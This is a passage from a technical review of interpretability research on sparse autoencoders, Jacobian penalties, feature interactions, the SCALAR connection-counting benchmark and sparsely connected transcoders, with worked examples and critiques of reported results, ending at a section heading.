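The replacement may not be necessary. Apart from fixed scaling factors, the Jacobian of layer normalization is a multiple of the identity matrix minus two matrices of rank one. Multiplying it by 32 decoder directions therefore takes little computation, as long as one never writes out the full matrix. Avoiding the replacement would let researchers study the original model.

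Attention is a harder problem because each token can affect all later ones. Fillingham and colleagues calculate that for GPT-2 small and a text of 1,024 tokens, the full Jacobian of an attention layer would take about 2.25 terabytes. Keeping only active latents helps less than it does for an MLP. With 32 active latents per token, the text has 32,768 active input latents and as many active output latents, which form roughly half a billion pairs in which the input latent comes no later than the output latent.

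A later project, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, also aims for sparse connections but builds them into transcoders that span several layers, to cover more of a model's computation than a single MLP.

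## What first derivatives miss about feature interactions

Jacobian sparse autoencoders measure connections by first derivatives, which capture only the effects of small changes in one feature at a time. Networks also respond to large changes and to changes in several features at once, so two features can interact even if the Jacobian entry between them is zero. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee sparse connections, although sparse connections always produce a sparse Jacobian.

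### How a zero derivative can hide a dependence

Suppression is the simplest case. Suppression occurs in *y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1. The sum inside the ReLU is −0.6, so the neuron is off and both derivatives are zero. But only *b* keeps it off, since setting *b* to zero raises *y* to 0.4. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also assign *b* zero attribution, because the sum is negative all along the path from the baseline.

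A neuron that computes *y* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5) outputs 0 when only one input rises from 0 to 1, but 0.5 when both do. Its derivatives at (0, 0) are zero, so they miss this interaction, as does testing one large change at a time. At (1, 1), each derivative is 1, so derivative times activation attributes a total of 2 to the inputs, four times the actual output. Integrated gradients, with the bias held fixed, attribute 0.25 to each input because the neuron is active for only the last quarter of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and these attributions add up to the correct 0.5.

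A product, *y* = *ab*, behaves similarly. At (0, 0) both first derivatives are zero, and the joint effect appears only in the mixed second derivative, ∂²*y*/∂*a*∂*b* = 1. Products are common in transformers because gated MLPs and attention multiply quantities that depend on the input.

To measure a joint effect directly, one can compute *y* four times, with both inputs present, with each one alone and with neither:

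$$I = y(a,b) - y(a,0) - y(0,b) + y(0,0)$$

If the two effects simply add, *I* is zero. The table compares *I* with the other measures for input *b* and includes a plain average for contrast.

| Function | Input (*a*, *b*) | *y* | Derivative | Integrated gradients | Ablation | Joint effect *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2*a* − *b*) | (0.2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
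| *ab* | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a* + *b*)/4 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Integrated gradients give the same result for the second and fourth functions, although only the second needs both inputs. Correct totals therefore don't show whether features work together or separately.

### Are the functions between latents close to linear?

If a later latent is a linear function of an earlier one, the derivative is the same everywhere and predicts large changes as well as small ones. Farnik and colleagues tested for this linearity in their own dictionaries. They took an active input latent and an active output latent on a real token, varied the input latent over its usual range, and held the other input latents fixed.

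Of 10,000 such functions, 88 percent were linear. Another 10 percent had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to a threshold and then jumps onto a straight line. The remaining 2 percent had neither shape. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues also lowered the input latent by 1, a large change given its median value of 2.5. The derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs.

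This is good evidence that single derivatives are usually accurate in these MLPs, but the percentage makes the result look stronger than it is. Most pairs of JSAE latents hardly interact, so a prediction of no effect is usually right. The success rate for pairs that do interact would be more informative.

The failures also affect connection counts. In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 2.1 percent of the sampled pairs had a derivative near zero but a large change in the output latent. With 1,024 active pairs per token, that is about 21 missed connections. Farnik and colleagues traced these cases to input latents that were just above a jump, so lowering them by 1 switched the output latent off. TopK probably causes many of the jumps, since an output latent that falls out of the top 32 drops to zero.

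Changing one latent at a time can't detect a product. If *b* is fixed, *ab* is a perfectly linear function of *a*, and the reverse is also true, so a layer that computed nothing but products would pass the test. Pythia's MLPs have no gates, but ordinary neurons can combine to form products. For example, two neurons that respond roughly like squares can compute

$$(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$$

where the *a*² and *b*² terms cancel and only the joint effect remains. Farnik and colleagues did measure second derivatives and found them close to zero for most pairs, but these were with respect to a single latent, so they would be zero here too.

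The test also leaves out inactive latents, which may include suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are off. The team's graphs include only active features by default, so they found the suppressed ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. They suggest searching more generally for features that a single ablation would activate. They also warn against filtering connections by how often two features are active together. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the filter removes a real connection.

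The penalty on the Jacobian may contribute to the linearity. Farnik and colleagues found a noticeably higher share of linear functions with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs. The MLP is the same in both cases, so the penalty must lead training to choose latents that the MLP connects more linearly. Some of the increase may come from pairs that no longer interact, because a constant function is also linear. The results for JSAEs don't show that Jacobians are equally reliable for other dictionaries. They also don't apply to attention, which the team did not test.

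### Measurements of joint effects

Researchers have measured joint effects most thoroughly for attention heads. The usual method is activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt but replaces a component's activation with its value from another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the result combines the component's own effect with its interaction with the rest of the model. They separate the two with four runs, using the formula for *I* with the component as one input and everything that bypasses it as the other.

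They also prove how this interaction relates to second derivatives. If the later part of the network is smooth,

$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where *δ*_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *δ*_B is the change in what bypasses it, and *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the later network is linear over that region, and it tends to grow as the two prompts become less alike.

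In their main example, GPT-2 small must name the right person to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". Putting one important attention head's normal activation into a run on an altered prompt raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58. Removing the same activation from a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29. The interaction accounts for the difference, −2.28. The head ranked first among the model's 144 heads by one measure and twelfth by the other.

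Groups of heads interact strongly too. Earlier research had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed, so no single number could describe their effect in both cases.

Backup heads also complicate this, because they take over when the main heads fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the main and backup heads together in GPT-2 small had an effect of 1.30, while the effects of the eleven separate removals added up to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. Removing one of two features changes nothing if either is enough to produce the effect, and adding one to an altered run changes nothing if both are necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness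 in Language Models* (2025) proves that neither kind of patching completely recovers both kinds of circuit, so a thorough search needs both kinds of patching.

How much these interactions matter depends on the task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, ranking heads with and without the interaction gave nearly identical results (correlation 0.996). For the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE latents on subject–verb agreement, so their results may not carry over to tasks with stronger interactions.

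SAE latents might interact less than attention heads, which are large components. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and in several other settings. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They recorded how each removal affected the model's output on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts. Then they fitted two models of these effects, one that adds up the effects of single latents and another that also includes a term for each pair.

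Single effects explained most of the variation but left some unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. In 18 combinations studied more closely, the order of the subsets predicted from single effects had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true order, and adding pairs raised this to 0.996. Halving the size of the removals made the effects more additive in eight of nine cases, as expected if large changes cause much of the interaction.

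Ma and colleagues also rotated the axes within the space that the 16 latents span. In all 18 combinations, the effects of the original latents were closer to additive than those of the rotated axes. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left 2 percent of the variation unexplained for the latents and 12 percent for the rotated axes. This suggests that SAE latents align better with the later computation than arbitrary directions do.

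However, part of the gap may come from the on-or-off design. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and the output is the square of that activation. The output is 4 with the latent and 0 without it, so there is no interaction. If a rotation splits the latent into two parts that each contribute 1 to the activation, the output is 1 with either part alone and 4 with both, not the 2 that an additive effect would give, so the squaring now appears as an interaction. Spreading a few strong latents over 16 axes could therefore reduce additivity even if the latents had no special meaning.

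Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions, which are vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in Llama-3.1 8B. Single effects left 64 percent of the variation in the model's response on a set of exam questions unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39 percent. Some of the remainder may be fitting error, since the estimates come from a limited sample, but interactions among three or more directions probably contribute. Steering pushes activations further from their normal values than removing features does, so this result is better evidence about how interventions combine than about ordinary computation.

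These measurements take a lot of compute. A set of 16 latents has 65,536 subsets, and Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them for each prompt. A dictionary of 32,000 latents has about 512 million pairs. Their method also measures effects on the model's output, while an interaction graph needs effects on each later feature.

### What freezing attention and normalization leaves out

Some attribution methods avoid nonlinear interactions by treating parts of the network as constant. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. They also replace the MLPs with transcoders, so the input to each latent becomes an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error terms.

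A graph computed with fixed attention patterns doesn't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but it omits the important step of how the second "Aunt" led the model to attend to the name after the first. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" but doesn't show how the model recognized the right option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases like these.

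Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of this information. Before normalization across positions, the attention score between two positions is a product of their residual-stream vectors. Writing each vector as a sum of SAE latents gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i\, z'_j\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

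where *z*ᵢ are the activations at the position that is attending, *z*′ⱼ are those at the position it might attend to, *d* are the latents' directions, and *W*_QK is the head's weight matrix. Each term is a joint effect of two latents, as in the example *y* = *ab*.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a strong term linked features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. To test it, Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at "Sally" only where selected heads used them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed the model's answer.

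This approach makes the graph larger. With 100 active latents at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs per head. Positions also compete for attention, so a high score has little effect if another position scores higher. To identify which heads carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues had to use SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, which meant that attributions through the MLPs were no longer linear and might hold only for the particular prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a shorter description by splitting the space in which heads compute these scores into a few interpretable components.

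Holding the normalization denominator constant causes a different error. Doubling the whole vector normally leaves the output unchanged, but it doubles the output when the denominator is fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions in their linearized model with those in the original model. One layer after the intervention, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over further layers. The predicted sizes were sometimes far off, and the team suspects that the fixed denominators are the cause.

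Fixing the denominator also makes an interaction graph look sparser than the computation it describes, because it removes all the connections that normalization creates between features.

Arora and colleagues' attribution method, RelP, fixes the same two quantities and part of the MLP's activation function, SiLU. SiLU multiplies a neuron's input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*, but RelP treats the factor as constant. Suppose a suppressing feature holds a neuron's input at −3, and removing the feature would raise the input to 2. The neuron's output would rise by 1.90, but RelP predicts a rise of only 0.24 because it fixes the factor at 0.047, its value at −3.

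RelP also halves the derivative wherever two quantities are multiplied. For *y* = *ab* with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, multiplying each input by its derivative assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. Halving the derivatives assigns 3 to each, which adds up to the output of 6. But these scores don't show that each input's effect depends on the other. Because Arora and colleagues test the chosen units in the original model, bad approximations can make their circuits larger or less accurate, but can't make a poor circuit look good.

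### Ways to measure second-order interactions

The Hessian is the most direct extension of the Jacobian. For an MLP without gates, the joint effect of input latents *j* and *k* on an active output latent *i* is

$$H_{i,jk} = \sum_{\ell}\big(e_i\cdot w^{\text{out}}_{\ell}\big)\,\phi''(h_\ell)\,\big(w^{\text{in}}_{\ell}\cdot d_j\big)\big(w^{\text{in}}_{\ell}\cdot d_k\big)$$

This is the earlier formula for a Jacobian entry, except that a neuron now contributes only if both input latents drive it, and the curvature *φ*″ replaces the slope. With 32 active latents on each side, each token has 15,872 such entries for pairs of different input latents, compared with 1,024 entries in the Jacobian.

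The Hessian, too, only describes a function near the point where it is computed. A ReLU has no curvature except at its threshold, so the second derivatives of ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5) are zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though the neuron is active only when both inputs are on. Smoother activation functions spread the curvature over a wider range, but it still shrinks with distance from the threshold. Averaging the Hessian over a large change, as in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' formula, solves this problem but requires more computation.

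Researchers have proposed searching crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, for pairs of features that drive the same neuron with similar strength. If two features contribute 2 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, its output is 1, but treating them separately would give 2 + 0 = 2. If they contribute 2 and 0.01, the output is 2.01 either way. Averaging the relative strengths over neurons and data would give a ranking of pairs to examine. The ranking would cover large changes as well as small ones, but it could include pairs whose effects on different neurons later cancel. For attention, the researchers propose comparing a pair's contribution to the attention score with the average contribution.

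*PolySAE* (2026) instead adds products of latents to the dictionary, so its decoder rebuilds activations from single latents and from products of two or three. One learned pair combines "coffee" and "star" in contexts about Starbucks. The learned pairs don't simply reflect how often two latents are active together. But these products describe activations at one place in a network, so they don't measure interactions between layers.

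Another option is to change the network so that its interactions have an exact formula. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study MLPs that multiply two linear functions of the input and have no other nonlinearity. With SAEs on both sides, and leaving aside their reconstruction errors, each output latent is

$$z^{\text{out}}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j,k} B_{ijk}\, z_j\, z_k\Big)$$

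The entries *B*ᵢⱼₖ depend only on the weights of the MLP and the dictionaries, so they are the same for every input and for changes of any size. The number of entries grows with the cube of the dictionary size, although only those for active latents matter on any one token.

In a six-layer model that writes simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output latent that activates on words such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". Its strongest interactions were between latents for negation and latents that promote negative words. Neither kind had much effect without the other, so the feature needs both kinds of input together.

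To simplify such a table, Pearce and colleagues write the output as a weighted sum of squares, where each square is of the input's component along one direction and the weights can be positive or negative. The two largest weights for this latent were 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two features would give two weights of equal size and opposite sign, because 4*ab* = (*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)². In larger models, two directions were enough to approximate most output latents with a correlation above 0.75.

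But few existing models have bilinear MLPs. Pearce and colleagues found that models with bilinear MLPs performed as well as ordinary models after the same training time, and slightly worse after the same amount of data. Even where the method applies, an output latent that needs only two directions may still have connections to hundreds of input latents, because each direction can mix that many.

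## A benchmark that counts the connections a dictionary needs

Researchers usually evaluate dictionaries one at a time. *SAEBench*, for example, has eight measures, including ones for how interpretable the latents are and how well they separate different concepts. Fillingham and colleagues argue that such evaluations don't measure the connections between dictionaries. In November 2025 they introduced SCALAR, a benchmark that scores a pair of dictionaries by how many connections the model needs between them. They used it to compare ordinary TopK SAEs with Jacobian SAEs and with their own design, the Staircase SAE.

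### From ranked connections to a score

Fillingham and colleagues use the same kind of edge ablation as the tests of the local interaction basis. They rank all connections between the two dictionaries by root-mean-square integrated gradients, keep only the top *n*, and run the model with the rest removed.

Let *D*(*n*) be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the reduced model. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero if they are identical. If *N* is the number of possible connections, the absolute and relative scores are

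$$S_{\text{abs}} = \int_1^N D(n)\,dn, \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_{\text{abs}}}{N}$$

Lower scores are better. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, uses a similar area so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single circuit size. MIB measures circuit size as a share of the edges in a given network. SCALAR compares dictionaries of different sizes, so it matters whether connections are counted or taken as a share of the total.

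*D* stays above zero even with every connection in place, because the dictionaries rebuild the activations imperfectly. This remaining error can make up most of the score. Suppose two dictionaries have 512 latents each, which gives 262,144 possible connections, and *D* is 2 until the 100 most important connections are present and 0.1 after that. The absolute score is about 26,400. If the model needs 1,000 connections instead of 100, the score rises only to about 28,100. But if it needs 100 and the remaining error is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the score is about 29,000. A slightly less accurate pair of dictionaries can therefore score worse than a pair that needs ten times as many connections.

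Fillingham and colleagues also tried a variant that compares the reduced model with the model that has both dictionaries and all their connections. This removes most of the influence of reconstruction, but it lets bad dictionaries score well. For example, if the later latents never activate, removing connections changes nothing and the score is a perfect zero. In the third layer of their small model, the strongest Jacobian penalty they tried improved the score on this variant from 102,700 to 9,500, while the ordinary score worsened from 156,900 to 402,700.

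### How the absolute and relative scores can mislead

Both scores also depend on dictionary size, in opposite ways. The table shows three invented pairs. For each pair, the divergence is 2 until all the needed connections are present and 0 afterwards.

| Latents in each dictionary | Possible connections | Connections needed | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
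| 500 | 250,000 | 300 | 600 | 0.0024 |
| 500, plus 500 that never activate | 1,000,000 | 300 | 600 | 0.0006 |

The smallest pair has the best absolute score, although every latent in it connects to every other. Adding latents that never activate leaves the absolute score unchanged but makes the relative score four times better. Fillingham and colleagues point out both problems, so they report both scores, but their headline results for Staircase SAEs use the relative score.

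### Staircase autoencoders

If researchers train a separate dictionary at each layer, the same feature may appear as one latent at one layer and as three narrower latents at the next. The graph then shows three connections where the network may have kept a single feature. Fillingham and colleagues cite a published circuit in which several latents for plural nouns connect densely across layers.

Staircase SAEs are meant to prevent this by sharing latents between layers. The first dictionary has a chunk of *n* latents. The second has the same *n* latents and *n* new ones, the third has both of these chunks and another *n*, and so on. If *W*_enc and *W*_dec are the shared matrices, dictionary *i* uses the part that belongs to the first *ni* latents:

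$$z^{(i)} = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{[1:ni]}(x - b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}) + b_{\text{enc}}^{(i)})\big)$$

A feature that persists from one layer to the next can keep the same latent, with the same encoder and decoder directions. Each dictionary has its own biases, so training can switch off an earlier latent where it isn't useful by giving it a large negative bias. Staircase SAEs can therefore represent anything that separate SAEs with *n* latents each can. Their extra biases add about 1.5 percent more parameters.

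In the small model, Staircase SAEs also harmed the model's predictions less than separate SAEs with the same number of parameters. Sharing one full set of latents among all the layers didn't work as well.

The sharing works only if later layers help to train the earlier chunks. When Fillingham and colleagues trained each layer's new latents on that layer alone, the later dictionaries rarely used the earlier chunks and performed worse than ordinary SAEs.

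### Scores on a small transformer and GPT-2 small

Fillingham and colleagues ran most of their experiments on their own 216,000-parameter transformer, which predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. They compared dictionaries across the MLP alone, across the whole MLP step (including normalization and the residual stream that bypasses the MLP), and across entire transformer layers.

Jacobian SAEs, which penalize connections during training, improved the score across the MLP by 24.5 percent in the second layer and 9.6 percent in the third, but were 14.1 percent worse in the fourth. In the first layer they scored seven times as high as TopK SAEs, but both scores were tiny compared with those in the other layers. The comparison slightly favours Jacobian SAEs because the team used the best-scoring penalty for each layer.

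Fillingham and colleagues report a total improvement of 8.54 percent, but this figure comes from adding scores in different units. Their table gives the scores of the first two layers in tens of thousands and those of the last two in hundreds of thousands. Adding the entries without converting them yields 8.54 percent. With all scores in the same units, the total falls from about 348,000 to 345,000, or 1.1 percent, which is less than the stated uncertainty in the third layer's score alone. The same mistake affects the totals for Staircase SAEs on the small model.

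| Comparison with TopK SAEs | Absolute score, as reported | Absolute score, common units | Relative score, as reported | Relative score, common units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian SAEs, MLP alone | 8.5% better | 1.1% better | 8.5% better | 1.1% better |
| Staircase SAEs, MLP step | 19.2% better | 3.1% better | 59.7% better | 51.7% better |
| Staircase SAEs, whole layer | 29.5% worse | 63.8% worse | 63.2% better | 72.0% better |
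| Staircase SAEs, MLP step in GPT-2 small | 22.6% worse | 22.6% worse | 38.7% better | 38.7% better |

The team tested three of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They also asked people to compare 1,000 latents from each kind of dictionary without knowing which was which. The evaluators preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. Sharing latents between layers apparently didn't make them harder to interpret.

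### What the 60 percent improvement means

Most of the improvement in the relative score comes from dividing by a larger number of possible connections. Across the MLP step, Staircase pairs have twice as many as TopK pairs, so the relative score would improve by 50 percent even if the absolute score stayed the same. The corrected improvement is 51.7 percent. The absolute score improved only in the first layer, where it fell from 108,000 to 48,100. In the other three layers it rose by about 2 to 10 percent.

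Across whole layers the difference in size is much larger, because each new dictionary contains all the earlier chunks. From the first layer to the last, Staircase pairs have 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many possible connections as TopK pairs. If the absolute scores had stayed the same, the extra connections alone would have improved the relative scores by 50, 83, 92 and 95 percent. The actual improvements were 53, 73, 83 and 89 percent, which is less in every layer after the first.

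The relative scores also treat unmeasured parts of a curve as if the divergence there were zero. Fillingham and colleagues stopped every curve for the small model at 262,144 connections, which is all of them for a TopK pair but only 5 percent for the largest Staircase pair. They then divided the area under the measured part by the full number of possible connections. This gives the Staircase pair a relative score of 0.08, against 0.72 for TopK, although its average divergence over the measured part was 1.6. If adding connections never makes the predictions worse, a score based on the whole curve would lie between 0.08 and 1.6, so it could be better or worse than that of TopK.

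The results for GPT-2 small are weaker still. The team measured the divergence at only four points (1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 connections) on three prompts. A TopK pair has about 604 million possible connections, so the curve covers less than 0.2 percent of them, and 99 percent of its range lies between the last two points. Over this range, the average divergence was between 6 and 10, depending on the layer and the type of dictionary. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, assuming natural logarithms. The comparison is therefore mostly between reduced models that predict text very badly.

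The effort of inspecting a circuit depends on the number of connections rather than their share of the possible ones. By number, Staircase SAEs have an advantage only in the small model's first layer. Ordinary SAEs with equally wide dictionaries would make a fairer comparison. Fillingham and colleagues trained some to compare how well they reconstruct activations, but don't report their connection scores.

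### How many features pass through?

In the small model, 55 to 75 percent of the latents active at a given layer of the staircase SAEs were reused from earlier layers' chunks. This doesn't show that most features persist, because earlier chunks make up half of the second dictionary and four-fifths of the fifth. If each layer used all its latents equally often, 50 to 80 percent of the active ones would come from earlier chunks.

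Reusing a latent's weights also doesn't mean that the feature stays active from layer to layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single dictionary on the residual stream at every layer. Over many tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token they were often active at only one, although the researchers had expected them to stay active at later layers once they switched on. Latents stayed active across layers more often in larger models. To show that a Staircase latent represents a feature that passes through several layers, one would have to find it active at successive layers on the same token.

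Fillingham and colleagues say their figure is compatible with an earlier study of GPT-2 small. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used separately trained dictionaries and counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer. One such feature, for words related to panic, was present in six consecutive layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80 percent in the later layers.

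The Staircase figure is a share of the latents active on text, so common features count more, while Balcells and colleagues count every latent in the dictionary once. Their result also depends on the threshold of 0.95, which they chose by judging whether automatic descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. With a lower threshold, they would have counted more features as passing through. They may also have missed some because two dictionaries trained separately can divide the same feature differently. They looked for the vanished features in the part of the next layer's activations that its dictionary didn't reconstruct, but didn't find them. They suggest that these features may have split or merged with others.

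Results from Gemma 2, a different model family, don't show the same decline in later layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched latents by the similarity of their weights and found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the first layers and more after the tenth. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that after layer 18 of the 2-billion-parameter version, fewer new features emerged and most features came from preceding layers. The models, dictionaries and definitions of a match differ, so these studies don't establish how common pass-through features are in general.

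### Does passing a feature along count as computation?

The residual stream is a running sum, so a feature can persist without any MLP or attention head acting on it. If a graph includes a connection for every layer a feature persists through, the graph's size depends partly on how long features persist and not only on what the network does with them. A layer that did nothing would have a perfectly sparse graph, with one connection for each feature.

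*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example in which two successive MLPs combine two features into a third. All three then remain in the stream. With a separate dictionary at each layer, the graph has 13 latents, and most of its arrows only show that a feature persists. Three features and the connections that create the third would be enough to describe the computation. Crosscoders are meant to give this shorter description, since their latents span several layers.

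However, a persistent feature isn't always carried forward passively. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and found that most features changed direction substantially from layer to layer, even where they remained strong. In another experiment, MLPs seemed to relay many features in a different direction without changing them nonlinearly. These changes in direction may also explain why later layers in the Staircase experiment rarely used latents trained only on earlier layers.

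Whether to count such relaying as computation depends on what the graph is for. Moving a feature to a new direction adds no information, so an explanation of why the model gave an answer can often leave it out. But it uses some of the model's weights, so a complete account of what those weights do has to include it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph that skips the intermediate steps probably differs from the model's actual causal structure.

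Laptev and colleagues separate the cases by comparing a latent's direction in the residual stream with the closest directions in the stream one layer earlier and in the outputs of attention and the MLP. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the feature probably passed through. If only attention or the MLP has one, the feature is probably new. If both the stream and one of these do, the layer probably processed an existing feature. To test the matches, they removed the matching earlier latent and checked whether the later one turned off. For matches in the earlier stream, removing the closest match was much more effective than removing one chosen at random from the five closest.

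Scoring these groups separately would show whether a method simplifies the computation of new features or only the relaying of old ones. Fillingham and colleagues tested Staircase SAEs only across steps that include the bypass, so their scores mix the two. They tested Jacobian SAEs across the MLP alone, which excludes features that persist through the bypass but not features that the MLP relays. Relaying may explain many of the connections in those SAEs, since in most of the strongly connected pairs that Farnik and colleagues describe, both latents respond to the same thing.

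## Transcoders trained with a limited number of connections

Jacobian SAEs weaken connections on each token, across one MLP at a time. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025), Jacob Drori tried a stricter version of this idea by building a replacement for most of a language model in which each latent depends on a small set of earlier latents that stays the same on every input. Drori wrote that if this can't be made to work, the intuition that each feature should affect and depend on only a few others may need to change.

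### Masked virtual weights

The replacement model has two dictionaries at each layer, a sparse autoencoder for the output of attention and a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, so the input to a later latent is approximately a sum of the earlier latents' activations, each multiplied by a virtual weight. For a transcoder latent *j* at layer *m* and a later latent *i* at layer *n*, the virtual weight counts everything that *j* writes before *i* reads:

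$$V_{ij} = e_i \cdot \sum_{\ell=m}^{n-1} d_j^{(\ell)}$$

where *d*ⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the direction that *j* contributes to the MLP output at layer *ℓ*. If *i* belongs to an attention autoencoder, the signal also passes through the attention heads, so there is a virtual weight for each head.

Drori multiplies each virtual weight by a mask entry *M*ᵢⱼ, which is either 1 or 0. Leaving out attention and the scaling by layer normalization, the activation of latent *i* is

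$$z_i = \text{TopK}\Big(c_i + \sum_{j} M_{ij}\,V_{ij}\,z_j\Big)$$

where *c*ᵢ is a direct contribution from the token embeddings, and TopK applies to all the latents in a dictionary together.

In ordinary dictionaries, a mask like this can remove much of a latent's input. Suppose a latent has virtual weights of 0.8 and −0.5 from two latents with activations 2 and 1, and virtual weights of 0.02 from 60 others with activation 1. The first two contribute 1.1 in total, and the other 60 contribute 1.2, so removing the 60 weak connections removes more than half of the input. Drori trains the dictionaries and the mask together so that the dictionaries can learn not to rely on many weak connections.

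Because the mask is fixed, the resulting graph is sparse over all inputs. The mask can also keep a connection through which one latent suppresses another, even if the two are never active together, because removing it would switch the second latent on where it should be off.

The graph leaves out some of the computation. Drori copies the attention patterns and normalization scales from the original model, which leaves the same gaps as in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs. The direct contribution from the token embeddings also has no mask, so a latent that responds to a particular word could get most of its input from the embeddings and still seem to have very few connections.

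### Two forward passes and four losses

Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the first pass, which Drori calls vanilla, every dictionary takes the language model's real activations as input, as in ordinary training. In the second, the sparsely connected pass, each latent receives only the inputs included in the equation above, so any error in an early layer affects the later ones.

The loss is a weighted sum of four terms. Two are the reconstruction errors of the two passes. A faithfulness term keeps the second pass close to the first, and the last term penalizes the number of connections the mask keeps.

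Training on the second pass alone would work poorly, because the early dictionaries' errors would give later ones meaningless inputs. The dictionaries might also learn to compute the right activations in a different way from the original model. Drori expected the first pass to prevent this, since each dictionary has only one hidden layer and, in that pass, receives real activations.

To learn the mask, Drori gives every connection an adjustable score and keeps the connection if the score exceeds a threshold. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the mask's derivative with respect to the score is zero. Drori instead trains with the derivative of a smooth function, which is called a straight-through estimator.

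The mask takes a lot of memory because it has one entry for each pair of latents in different dictionaries. Drori used 12 dictionaries of 4,096 latents, which form 66 pairs of dictionaries, so the mask has about 1.1 billion entries for a model with only 70 million parameters. The number of entries grows with the square of both the dictionary size and the number of layers. Drori suggested keeping only about 1,000 candidate connections per latent, chosen by how often latents are active together. But this would discard connections in which one latent always suppresses another, as Ameisen and colleagues warned about such filters. Drori also suggested computing virtual weights only between latents that are active in the first pass. This would take 256 weights per token for each pair of dictionaries instead of 16.8 million, but the second pass would then depend on the first to determine which latents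 to consider.

### Results on Pythia-70m

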